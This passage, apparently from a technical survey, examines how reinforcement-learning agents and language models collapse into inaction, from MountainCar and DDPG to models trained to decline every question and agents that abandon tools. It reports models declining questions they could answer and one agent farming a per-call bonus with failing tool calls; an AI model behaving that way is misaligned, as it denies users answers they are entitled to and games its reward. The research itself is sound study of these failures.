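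The escort transform of Mei and colleagues replaces the softmax. It makes each probability proportional to $|\theta_a|^q$, which changes the factor $\pi(a)$ in the update to $\pi(a)^{1-1/q}$. With $q = 2$, an action with a probability of 0.0001 gets a factor of 0.01. Mei and Osband keep the softmax but mostly suppress the updates from actions that are both rare and worse than average, because these actions make passing look good. Their method escaped much faster than the ordinary method, which needed over 7,000 updates from the same starting point. They call their bound on the escape time logarithmic, but it also contains a factor of one over the total probability of all actions other than passing, so it is still large for an agent that almost always passes. With only two actions, there is no third action to suppress, so the method gives no improvement.

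Li and colleagues point out that natural policy gradients avoid the exponential delay, and they see this as a reason for the practical success of PPO, which builds on the same idea. Yet PPO left the car in *PC-PG* parked in its valley. Both results can hold because the theory assumes that the agent knows the exact gradient, while an agent that never reaches the hilltop has no data about it.

### What it costs to try in MountainCar

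The parked car's task has a simple enough reward rule to calculate how often an agent that is still learning must succeed for trying to earn more reward than staying parked. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* subtracts $0.1a^2$ from the reward at each step for pushing with force $a$ between −1 and 1, and ends an episode after at most 999 steps. The engine can add at most 0.0015 to the car's speed per step, while gravity takes off up to 0.0025 on the steepest slope. The car therefore can't drive straight up and has to rock back and forth to build up speed.

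A driver that picks each force at random between −1 and 1 loses a thirtieth of a point per step on average, or 33.3 points in a failed episode. Successful episodes end early and cost less. If they last half as long on average, a success is still worth about 83 of its 100 points after effort, and trying beats standing still when

$$83.3\,p > 33.3\,(1-p)$$

which means a success rate of at least 29%. A driver that always uses full force, in a random direction, needs about 67%. One that pushes gently, with a typical force of 0.3, needs only about 9%, but gentle pushes are less likely to get the car up the hill.

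Discounting makes late success less valuable. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reaching the goal at step 342 is worth about 3.2 points at the start, roughly equal to the discounted effort penalty the random driver has accumulated by then. Reaching it any later isn't worth the attempt, even if success is certain.

The documentation of the original environment, Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, warns that an agent that doesn't reach the target soon enough will learn that it is better not to move, and then won't find the target any more.

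*GEP-PG* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) measured how often this happens with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions in which one network chooses the action and another estimates how good it is. In 1,000 trials with random noise on the actions, the car reached the goal within 50,000 steps 22% of the time. With noise on the network's weights instead, it did so 42% of the time. Even the higher figure means roughly one success per 90 full-length episodes, far below every break-even rate above.

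Colas and colleagues then ran a search for varied behaviour that ignored the reward. It reached the goal after fewer than 4,000 steps on average, while its policies were still essentially random. So the goal isn't hard to find, and DDPG mostly missed it because it was learning from the reward. Before the first success, all an agent can learn from the reward is that using less force reduces the penalty.

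An agent that doesn't use policy gradients can also become inactive. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) tested an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, in a version of the task where the episode continues after the car reaches the goal. When the agent's objective included terms that reward gaining information, it reached the goal in the first episode of every run. Without those terms, it reached the goal in the first episode of five of the ten runs, while its model was still random. It never did so after the second episode, because the better model made it stop exploring.

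### When the agent finds the reward and ignores it

Showing the agent some successes may not fix all this. When Colas and colleagues gave DDPG the data from their search, it did only slightly better on MountainCar than before. *The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) shows how such data can fail to help at all.

Matheron and colleagues tested DDPG on a very easy task. The agent starts at position 0 on a line and moves by at most 0.1 per step. Any step to the left of 0 earns 1 point and ends the episode. DDPG trained with its standard noise solved the task in 94% of runs. To rule out poor exploration as the cause of the failures, they then made one action in ten random, which guarantees at least a 5% chance of success on the first step of every episode. About 1% of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 training steps. All the failed agents always moved right, even though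 an average of about six rewarded steps appeared in the training data after each failed episode.

To see why, consider how DDPG learns. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return from taking action $a$ at position $s$. The actor, $\pi(s)$, outputs a single action, and training nudges it in whichever direction the critic's estimate rises:

$$\Delta \pi(s) \;\propto\; \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial a}\right|_{a=\pi(s)}$$

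Suppose the actor has drifted to always moving right by 0.1, which can happen within a few updates even without any reward. The critic correctly learns that a step across 0 earns 1 and that every other step leads to no reward, given what the actor will do next. Its estimate is therefore constant across actions, except for a jump where the step becomes large enough to cross 0. The actor's current action is in the flat region, where the slope is zero, so the actor doesn't change. The critic's estimates are already correct for this actor, so the critic doesn't change either.

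The gradient here is exactly zero, at least in the idealised version, whereas in the two-action problem it was tiny but positive. Good data make no difference. Matheron and colleagues replaced the agent's behaviour with perfect play after 20,000 steps, and the stuck runs still didn't recover. How early the agent found the reward mattered much more. If it found the reward in its first 50 steps, it always learned the task. If it hadn't found the reward after 1,600 steps, it learned the task in only 87% of runs.

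Half of the actors drift to the right, but only about 1% of runs get stuck, because a neural network can't represent a perfectly sharp jump in value. It usually produces a slope instead, which the actor can follow back to the reward. Two changes to the algorithm raised the success rate to 100%. One was to use the critic to rate 100 randomly chosen actions and move the actor towards the best of them. The other was to use soft actor-critic, an algorithm that keeps the policy random and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. The first change also improved results on two larger simulated robots with sparse rewards, though part of that improvement could come from avoiding other faults of DDPG.

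### Learning first, then collapsing

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) describes agents that learned to act well and then fell back to earning nothing, unlike the agents discussed so far, which never learned to act well.

Their agent bids for advertising space in five auctions per episode, where the higher bidder wins and pays what it bid. Its only rival always bids 5. The agent pays for each win straight away and receives the value of its wins at the end of the episode. In the settings that the paper documents for one state, each win adds 10, so a bid of $b$ earns

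$$r(b) = \begin{cases} 0 & b < 5 \\ 10 - b & b > 5 \end{cases}$$

Lower bids earn more, down to a bid of 5, but bids below 5 earn nothing. An agent can earn at most 25 per episode.

The researchers started the bids around a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the agent won from the outset and only had to learn to pay less. They trained it with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, which weights each action by the return that followed it, and with an actor-critic, which weights actions by a critic's estimates. Each setting was run with three random seeds. At the lowest of three learning rates, all REINFORCE runs improved briefly and then collapsed to almost zero. The clearest example is the actor-critic at its middle learning rate, where all three runs improved substantially, collapsed, and stayed near zero for the rest of the 500 rounds of training.

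The agents stayed inactive because they rarely sampled winning bids. If an agent loses all five auctions, its return is zero, and under REINFORCE without a baseline the episode contributes nothing to the update. A round contains 250 bids. If the mean bid falls to 4 and the spread stays at 0.5, about six of those bids still win. With a mean of 3 and the same spread, the agent can expect one winning bid in about 126 rounds. A single overshoot below the threshold can therefore remove nearly all the information that would lead the agent to raise its bids again.

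Kumar and colleagues tested several fixes. One rescales every update to about the same size, which prevents large jumps. Another replaces ReLU, the function that produces the network's outputs, with softplus. ReLU is flat at zero for every negative input, whereas softplus is smooth and never completely flat. The table shows how many runs ended with an average reward of at least 5, which the paper classes as sustained high reward.

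| Training | REINFORCE, 18 runs | Actor-critic, 9 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings | None high: 10 collapsed, 8 never earned much | 3 high but still learning slowly, 6 collapsed |
| Rescaled updates | All high | 6 high, 2 collapsed, 1 low |
| Softplus outputs | 15 high, 3 low | 3 high, 6 barely learned |
| Both | 17 high, 1 low | 4 still learning, 5 collapsed |

The fixes nearly eliminate the problem for REINFORCE but not for the actor-critic. With softplus outputs and learning rates ten and a hundred times higher than the one that worked, the actor-critic collapsed in all six runs. With ordinary random initial weights, 17 of 18 REINFORCE runs stayed at zero throughout. Starting the bids at 10 fixed this, but it isn't enough to prevent collapse, as the first row of the table shows, where all the runs started at 10. Subtracting a learned baseline made REINFORCE steadier at one learning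 rate but didn't prevent failure at a higher one.

In one actor-critic run near its collapse, the critic ranked a losing bid above a winning bid that was worth more. In a state with two auctions left and one earlier win, the losing bid was worth about 10, the value of that earlier win, and a winning bid just above 5 was worth about 15. The critic's estimates implied about 0 for the losing bid and −5 for the winning one, because they reflected the immediate cost of winning but not the payment at the end. The fixes did not address this error, and smaller updates only move the agent more slowly in the wrong direction.

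The evidence comes from one small simulation with a single fixed rival, networks four units wide and three seeds per setting. The best bid also lies right next to the cliff. The experiment didn't include PPO, which addresses overshooting more directly by limiting policy changes. The ReLU output may also have made the original settings unusually fragile, because its gradient is zero when its input is negative, so even a winning sample can't change the output. But the experiment shows that a competent agent learning from its own data can become passive because an update went slightly too far.

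### Inaction after punishment

An agent can also learn to stay inactive after a run of bad outcomes. Suppose that acting earns 2 points with probability 0.6 and loses 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.8, and that passing earns nothing. An agent records its average reward for each action and always takes the action with the highest average. If its first attempt at acting fails, its average for acting is −1, so it passes from then on and never collects the data that would correct that average. This happens to at least 40% of such agents. An agent that picks a random action one time in ten still acts in 5% of episodes, so its average for acting gradually recovers.

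Some researchers compare this to learned helplessness, the psychological finding that animals unable to stop an unpleasant event later fail to escape one they could avoid. *The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) proposes a remedy for trained agents based on the brain circuits thought to be involved. A network estimates the agent's "helplessness" by predicting how much punishment the agent will receive, based on its last 50 steps. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system replaces the agent's chosen action with a small random one, which is meant to restore a sense of control.

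Shahid tested this on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with a trap of 5 by 5 cells in the middle. The reward for reaching the goal is 10, and the penalty for an ordinary step is 0.01. The penalty for each step inside the trap is 0.1 in the paper's text but 2 on its map of the environment. One comparison agent used deep Q-learning (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the best one, and the other used DQN with a curiosity bonus. Over ten runs each, both almost never reached the goal, and once they entered the trap they stayed there for nearly the whole episode. The agent with the circuit learned to escape and had a high success rate.

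The experiment provides little evidence about inaction, because the agent can only move up, down, left or right and has no way to be inactive. The stuck agents moved in loops. The paper gives turning by five degrees as an example of a small restorative action, but the experiment used only the four moves.

The override also works only inside a trap zone whose location the designer supplied. There, the circuit adds a random move about every eleven steps. Shahid doesn't compare it with a system that adds random moves in the trap at the same rate without a helplessness network, so the results can't show that the network contributes anything. It is also odd that the DQN agents failed so completely. Even late in training they took one action in ten at random, and the penalty for each step in the trap was at least ten times the penalty outside it, so an agent with accurate value estimates would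 choose to leave.

Shahid then tested the trained agents on new kinds of trap without further training. In one, any action inside the trap sends the agent back to the start. The agent with the circuit did well there too, which Shahid takes as evidence of a general ability to recover from helplessness. But the override works only inside the trap, where every action has the same effect, so the agent must have succeeded for some other reason. Perhaps its ordinary policy had learned a route that avoids the middle of the grid.

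The analogy with animals is weakest on control, which is its most important part. Shahid notes that a lack of control over an unpleasant event makes an animal helpless, more than the event itself. The agents on the grid always had control, because they could walk out of the trap at any time. A test for learned helplessness would give two agents exactly the same punishments, let only one agent stop them by acting, and then compare the two on a new task where both can escape.

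## Models that learn to decline every question

Some language models have become passive because of a reward that was supposed to stop them from making things up. When a language model doesn't know the answer to a question, it often produces a plausible but false one, called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, partly blame grading. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues recommend scoring that stops penalising uncertainty, and several groups have used such scores as training rewards.

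### When answering is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, and declining earns 0. If the model would be right with probability $q$, answering earns on average

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda$$

This is positive when $q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$, so a rational agent answers above that threshold and declines below it. With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $\lambda = 4.5$ it is about 82%.

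With $\lambda = 4.5$, a model that gets 25% of hard questions right and 95% of easy ones loses an average of 3.125 points on each hard question it answers and earns 0.725 on each easy one. If 80% of the questions are hard, answering everything loses about 2.4 points per question, so declining everything is a big improvement. But answering only the easy questions would earn about 0.15 points per question overall. Declining everything is therefore suboptimal inaction, and the model only has to tell easy questions from hard ones to do better.

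### Why the KL anchor doesn't prevent silence

Che and colleagues, whose models went silent within ten update steps, explain mathematically how training can miss the better policy. They treat the choice to answer as a separate decision, with probability $p$ and log-odds $v$, which start at $v_0$. For a single question, the gradient on $v$ is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[(1+\lambda)\,q - \lambda - \beta\,(v - v_0)\big]$$

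The first part of the bracket is the average reward for answering. The last term comes from the KL anchor, with weight $\beta$, and pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. The factor $p(1-p)$, which also slowed down the idle agent in the two-action problem, shrinks both the reward's pull and the anchor's, so the anchor is weakest when the model has almost stopped answering.

For example, suppose the model starts by answering 88% of questions, and $\beta = 0.01$. By the time $p$ has fallen to 0.0001, the anchor's term in the bracket has grown to 0.11, but multiplying by $p(1-p)$ reduces it to about 0.00001. The same factor reduces the reward for answering an easy question from 0.725 to about 0.00007.

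The anchor does little to discourage silence either. The KL divergence between a completely silent policy and this starting point is $\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1. At $\beta = 0.01$ the anchor therefore subtracts about 0.02 points for total silence, which avoids a loss of about 2 points per question. An entropy bonus has the same weakness, as in the two-action problem. Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction would help, since that penalty grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, but trainers don't normally use that direction.

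### Three conditions for collapse

Che and colleagues prove that, in the class of policies they analyse, the collapse happens only if three conditions all hold. Two of them are that answering every question loses points on average and that the model can decline to answer during training.

The remaining condition is that all questions share a bounded readout. The model computes its log-odds of answering from the same few weights for every question, and can raise them only by a limited amount for one question relative to another. Training on hard questions therefore also lowers the log-odds for easy ones. In the example above, as long as the model answers both kinds equally often, the hard questions lower the shared part of the log-odds about 17 times as strongly as the easy questions raise it. If each question had its own $v$, it would rise for easy questions and fall for hard ones, and with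 a weak anchor nearly all questions would end up on the correct side of the threshold.

The model can still start answering again by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart, but the weight that separates them grows only with the logarithm of training time. In one simulation, a model that always chose its more likely option began answering again after about 33,000 units of time. When the clues to a question's difficulty were half or twice as strong, it still answered no questions after 10 million units.

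### Rising reward, fewer answers

The average reward is the probability of answering multiplied by the average reward for an answer. In the example it starts at about −2.1. If the model answers only 1% of both easy and hard questions, the average rises to about −0.02, although its answers are no better than before. Che and colleagues show that under their conditions the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time. The reward curve rises quickly and then levels off just below zero, much as it would for a model that has nearly finished learning. A model that had learned which questions to answer would have an average above zero. Recording how many easy questions and how many hard questions the model answers therefore helps to distinguish the two cases.

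GRPO can also unintentionally change the penalty's effect. Suppose it samples eight responses to a question, and seven decline. If the eighth is wrong and loses 4.5 points, its advantage is about −2.65. The advantage would be the same with a penalty of 1 point, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$. A right answer would get +2.65. Once answers are rare, training therefore encourages the model to answer whenever it is right more than half the time, even though the designer intended a threshold of 82%.

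While answers are still common, GRPO also speeds up the collapse, because its push on the answer rate shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. Che and colleagues checked this by training four weights on top of a frozen language model. The push scaled as $p^{0.507}$ under GRPO and $p^{0.951}$ under a plain mean baseline, close to the predicted exponents of 0.5 and 1. Some training recipes discard groups whose responses all score the same and sample new ones. In the calculations, this did not change the amount of collapse per sampled response.

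### The collapse in real language models

For the main experiment, Che and colleagues mixed short factual questions in the proportions used above. The model answered correctly only 15–35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. It had to begin each response with one of two tokens, meaning *answer* or *refuse*, and refusing ended the response. They trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B in three runs with $\lambda = 4.5$. They used a mean baseline without GRPO's division, so the division can't have caused the result.

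On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model could still answer correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer each question 256 times, it was right 94–97% of the time on average. In each run, accuracy on at least 432 of the 500 questions stayed above the 82% threshold at every check, with 95% confidence for each question.

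The penalties on hard questions taught the model to decline easy ones too, even though it was still earning a reward for answering them. In a control, the researchers kept the same questions, random numbers and KL anchor but set the advantages from the hard questions' rewards to zero. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000 at every measurement in all three runs. By the end, the reward gradient was exactly zero in the models that had stopped answering and 108 in the control. The anchor's gradient in the models that had stopped answering was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$.

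The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model in a single run. At the start, when given the option to decline, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. By step 10 it was declining almost every question, and its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Then, between steps 6,300 and 7,900, it started answering again with no change to the training. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the average reached only 0.65, so it was still declining many questions it could answer. The smaller models did not recover within 8,000 steps.

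These experiments cover a narrow case. Che and colleagues built the mixture so that answering everything would lose points. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, all the questions are short, and a single designated token determines whether the model answers. The proofs don't cover ordinary language models, which use the same weights for answers and refusals, even though the experiments tested such models.

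The first condition is realistic, though. A public leaderboard launched in 2025 scores right answers +1 and wrong ones −1. At launch, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero, so the others would have scored at least as well by declining every question.

### Reporting confidence instead of declining

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove declining from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Its reward is

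$$\alpha\,Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well stated confidence matches results. Only when people use the model does the system compare $c$ with the threshold and withhold answers that fall below it.

If the model is right with probability $q$ and reports confidence $c$, the average gradient on $c$ is $2(q-c)$. A model that is right 25% of the time and reports 90% gets a gradient of −1.3, and the gradient is zero only when the reported confidence is accurate. The gradient has no factor that shrinks as the model becomes more cautious, and every sampled response includes an answer to learn from.

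The weight $\alpha$ on correctness also matters. With $\alpha = 0$, a model that reports its confidence accurately gets an average reward of 0.79 if it is right 30% of the time, but 1 if it is always wrong and reports zero confidence. Training would then reward it for getting worse at hard questions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), an earlier method, adds correctness and the Brier score with equal weight, and proves that, among accurately reported answers, the one most likely to be right gets the highest reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses equal weights. Che and colleagues point out that equal weighting still leaves the gradient at zero for a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence, so they recommend a weight above 1 and used 2.

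In three runs on the small model, the share of questions with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the mean squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The single run on the larger model ended with 98% of questions above the threshold, 94% accuracy and a mean squared error of 0.05. The confidence came from a small readout attached to the model's internal state, so the experiments don't show whether the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

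Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, object to earlier confidence methods because a model that always answers will still hallucinate about things it doesn't know, however accurate its confidence. Withholding low-confidence answers at deployment largely deals with this objection, though the model still generates answers that nobody sees. Wei and colleagues let their models decline questions during training, and the models did not learn to decline every question.

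### Similar rewards that worked

TruthRL uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The table shows two models' results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, before and after training. With retrieval, the model also receives web pages that may contain the answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieval | 49% → 57% | 44% → 19% | 24% |
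| Qwen2.5 7B, with retrieval | 49% → 50% | 38% → 17% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 40% → 39% | 45% → 16% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no retrieval | 31% → 25% | 48% → 9% | 66% |

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also trained with this reward and avoided runaway refusal. Their own method raises the advantage of declining when most attempts at a question fail and lowers it when most succeed. They trained for only 20 steps on 656 questions, about two passes through the data, with one random seed.

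Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory. Both studies used $\lambda = 1$, so it made no difference that GRPO cancels the penalty. They also suggest that with selected questions or retrieved documents, a model that answers every question may not lose points on average, in which case the first condition isn't met. They warn that a rising average reward isn't evidence against collapse.

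This explanation fits the results with retrieval better than those without. Before training, Qwen without retrieval was wrong much more often than right, so answering everything would probably have lost points, assuming the training questions were about as hard as the test questions. After training, it still answered a third of the questions and got about three quarters of those right. In another test, with retrieval, Wei and colleagues gave 0.5 points for declining, which raises the accuracy threshold for answering to 75%. The model trained with this reward declined just 34% of questions, although even the version trained purely for accuracy got only 60% right.

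Losing points on average is therefore not enough to cause collapse. This is consistent with the theory, in which collapse also requires a shared, bounded readout. Wei and colleagues found that during training, declining became rarer in groups that contained a right answer and more common in groups that contained only wrong answers and refusals. Their models were apparently learning to tell these two kinds of question apart, and a bounded readout slows that learning.

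The same method can still fail when the grading changes. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model declined nearly every question. It got 3.6% wrong and practically none right. A rule-based grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes every question look harder, which may be why answering earned less reward than declining.

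### Silence on ordinary questions

The collapse has also occurred without a specially built mixture. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the TruthRL reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With batches of 64, the model soon declined every question and learning stopped. The effect was less extreme with larger batches. In their final comparison, the Llama model declined 54% of questions and Qwen2.5 7B declined 83%, while Qwen's share of right answers fell from 23% to 12%.

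They attribute this to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, which dominated early in training. In such a group, a refusal always gets a positive advantage. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the size of the reward is irrelevant here too. One refusal among seven wrong answers gets an advantage of 2.65 whether refusing scores 0.05 points or a full point more than a wrong answer.

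*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that a small reward for declining can teach an agent to decline almost every question. The agents searched Wikipedia before answering, and earned 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and a little for declining. When the reward for declining is 0.05, answering earns more on average if the agent is right more than 5% of the time. An agent trained from scratch reached 49% accuracy without that reward, but with it declined 99.9% of questions and got none right.

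Agents first trained on 5,000 worked examples from a stronger model did not learn to decline every question, even when declining earned 0.8 points. They declined 44% of questions and got 43% right. The examples probably helped because an agent without them fails most of its first searches, so declining looks better than searching until it learns to search, much as staying parked looks better to an untrained agent in MountainCar.

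Zhang and colleagues also found a way to train from scratch. They based the reward for declining each question on how often an earlier version of the agent had answered it correctly, and lowered the reward whenever the agent declined too many questions in a batch. At their preferred setting, the agent reached 46% accuracy and declined 25% of questions.

Gao and colleagues instead split training into two stages. In the first, half the questions give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a question has no effect on the model if none of its sampled answers is right. For the other half, declining earns a point if none of the sampled answers is right and loses a point otherwise. The second stage applies this rule to every question. On Natural Questions, the Llama model's share of right answers rose from 39% to 43%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 55% to 17%.

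The first stage needs both kinds of reward. When all its questions gave points only for right answers, the model stopped declining altogether. Rewarding declining in the second stage didn't bring it back, because the model no longer produced any refusals to reward.

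## Language-model agents that lose tool use and variety during training

A language-model agent makes many choices per task, and it can become passive in some of them while behaving normally in the rest. It can call tools, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a function that enlarges part of an image. The agent writes a request in a fixed format, a program carries it out, and the agent reads the result on its next turn. Training usually rewards only the final answer, which can teach an agent to write requests that fail, to stop using its tools, or to make much the same attempt every time.

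### When a successful group discourages tool calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines a version of GRPO for tasks with several turns. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage, which depends on the final answer. Correct code therefore gets negative credit if a later arithmetic mistake makes the answer wrong. Code in successful attempts gets positive credit, which would largely offset this if those attempts contained as much code, but failed attempts tend to contain more.

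Suppose right attempts earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. This version of GRPO counts each attempt's reward once per turn when it computes the group's mean and standard deviation. If right attempts contribute a share $p$ of the group's $M$ turns, the mean is $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the advantages are

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Let $m^+$ and $m^-$ be the average number of tool tokens per turn in right and wrong attempts, where tool tokens are the ones that make up the calls. Adding up the advantages on all the tool tokens gives

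$$pM\,m^+A^+ + (1-p)M\,m^-A^- = M\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(m^+ - m^-\right)$$

The total is negative whenever wrong attempts contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones, no matter how many attempts succeed. One example is a group with three correct attempts of 2 turns with 10 tool tokens each, and one wrong attempt of 4 turns with 80.

| | Three right attempts | One wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
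| Turns in total | 6 | 4 |
| Tool tokens in total | 30 | 80 |
| Tool tokens per turn | 5 | 20 |
| Advantage of each token | +0.816 | −1.225 |
| Summed credit on tool tokens | +24.5 | −98.0 |

All the attempts used the tool and three quarters succeeded, but the credit on tool tokens sums to −73.5. The sum would be zero if the wrong attempt had only 20 tool tokens. Ordinary GRPO, which counts each attempt once, would give a lower total here, about −121.

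Failed attempts contain more code than successful ones, largely because agents retry when a call fails. At the end of one training run, the agent made another call on its next turn after 89% of failed first calls, but after only 12% of successful ones. If the final answer is still wrong, every retry gets negative credit, even one that fixed the error.

The training recipe also averages its updates over tokens, so long attempts count for more than short ones. In the same training run, the summed credit on tool tokens was negative in 81% of batches, but it would have been negative in only 8% if every attempt had counted equally.

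### Steady tool use, worse tool calls

The agent in that run was Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to solve maths problems with Python over 500 training steps. It kept using the tool, making at least one call in 67.8% of attempts over the first 200 steps and 72.1% over the remaining 300. But the share of calls that executed successfully fell from 69.4% to 48.4%. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 39% at step 200 and fell to 27% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model trained without tools.

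A negative total doesn't necessarily mean fewer calls. The decision to open a call takes only a few tokens, and the rest of the penalty falls on the code. A negative advantage makes the sampled code less likely without indicating what to write instead, which may be why the calls got worse but not less frequent. Worse calls probably also make the total more negative. When more calls fail, the agent retries more, so its wrong attempts grow longer and contain more code. Wrong attempts averaged 1.1 calls in the first period and 2.0 in the second, while right attempts stayed close to 1.1.

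Removing the negative credit gives better evidence that it does harm. The proposed fix, transition-aware credit assignment, has three parts. If the average advantage on a group's tool tokens is negative, the first part adds the same amount to each token's advantage so that the average becomes zero. In the example above it adds 0.67, so tool tokens in right attempts get +1.48 and those in the wrong attempt get −0.56. The second part compares attempts at the same problem with and without tools, and favours whichever choice got more reward. The third stores tool calls from successful attempts and trains the model to reproduce them.

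| Model and task | Multi-turn GRPO | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, six maths benchmarks | 28.6% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, six maths benchmarks | 39.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, six maths benchmarks | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, six maths benchmarks | 13.6% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, coding (unit-test score) | 42.0 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, simulated online shopping | 56.8% | 67.2% |

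On the smallest Qwen model, leaving out the correction to the advantages lowered scores on the maths benchmarks by 3.0 percentage points, and leaving out either of the other parts lowered them by about as much. The models are small and the experiments don't measure how much results vary between training seeds, but the improvement appears in every setting.

### Agents that stop calling tools

In the same study, a different training method, ReTool, did produce an agent that avoided its tool. Over the first 100 steps, it called Python in only 1.5% of its attempts, compared with 76% under the fix. The training reward did not show this problem, because both agents got just under half of their training problems right. But the ReTool agent scored lower on the benchmarks, at 28.6% compared with 33.2%.

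The two-action problem helps to explain how this happens. If an agent calls a tool with probability $p$, succeeds with probability $q_{\text{tool}}$ when it does and $q_{\text{direct}}$ when it doesn't, the gradient on its log-odds of calling is

$$p(1-p)\,(q_{\text{tool}} - q_{\text{direct}})$$

Both success rates reflect the agent's current skill, so an agent that uses a tool badly will learn to avoid it, even if practice would have made the tool worthwhile. An unskilled agent in MountainCar learns to stay still for the same reason.

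Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, call this a learning trap. They first used 7,500 worked examples, about a quarter of them text-only, to teach a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text two operations, enlarging part of an image and selecting a frame of a video. The model still reasoned better in words than with these operations, and it could answer many of the training questions without them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that used the operations fell from about 55% to zero within 240 training steps.

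Su and colleagues then added a bonus for using an operation, equal to $\alpha(H - p)$ when the rate of use $p$ on that question is below a target $H$, and zero otherwise. In the simple model above, the rate settles where the bonus makes up for the lower success rate:

$$p = H - \frac{q_{\text{direct}} - q_{\text{tool}}}{\alpha}$$

With a target of 30%, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a gap of 10 percentage points, the agent keeps using the tool in 10% of its attempts. That gives it some practice, and the rate rises as the gap closes. If the gap is larger than $\alpha H$, here 15 points, the bonus is too small and the agent still stops using the tool.

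The real training run followed a similar course. Use of the operations fell for 50 steps, stayed level for about 150 more, and then rose to around 80%, well after the agent had stopped needing the bonus. The final model averaged 2.5 points higher across four benchmarks than the one trained without the bonus. Further training ended the avoidance, but only because the bonus had kept the agent using the operations.

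A bonus for activity can also produce activity without much purpose. Su and colleagues tried the same bonus on a model whose worked examples had never included a mistake and its correction. This model called the operations increasingly often, but a growing share of the calls failed. It ignored the error messages, worked out the answer in words, and received rewards for both the calls and the answer.

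*PyVision-RL* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interaction collapse" for the decline in tool calls and multi-turn reasoning. In its training setup, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus of 0.1 for every tool call, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Without the bonus, the number of tool calls dropped quickly and stayed low. The model trained without the bonus scored slightly higher early in training than the one trained with it, but fell behind after 500 steps.

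Rewarding each tool call can also penalize correct attempts that make fewer calls. If one correct attempt in a group makes one call and another makes four, they earn 1.1 and 1.4, so the first can get a negative advantage. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by training on the groups whose rewards vary most, which usually contain both right and wrong answers.

### Whether less tool use is a loss

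An agent that stops using a tool it no longer needs isn't passive in the sense used here. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) tested how much an image-zoom tool mattered to a model they trained to answer questions about the 3D position and orientation of objects. The model answered 54.5% correctly before this training.

| Training | Attempts using the tool, start → end | Accuracy |
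|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool forbidden throughout | 0% → 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers with the tool | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy bonus, tool forbidden | 0% → 0% | 57.8% |

Under ordinary training, accuracy rose while tool use almost disappeared, and forcing the agent to use the tool every time added less than a point. The best agent hardly used the tool by the end. But the entropy bonus helped only when the tool was available during training, so Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding that helps the agent learn and can then be removed. The differences of about a point are weak evidence, but the gap between 62.9% and 57.8% is more convincing. Ordinary training, the tool bonus and the entropy bonus ranked in the same order in a smaller experiment on medical images with a different set of tools.

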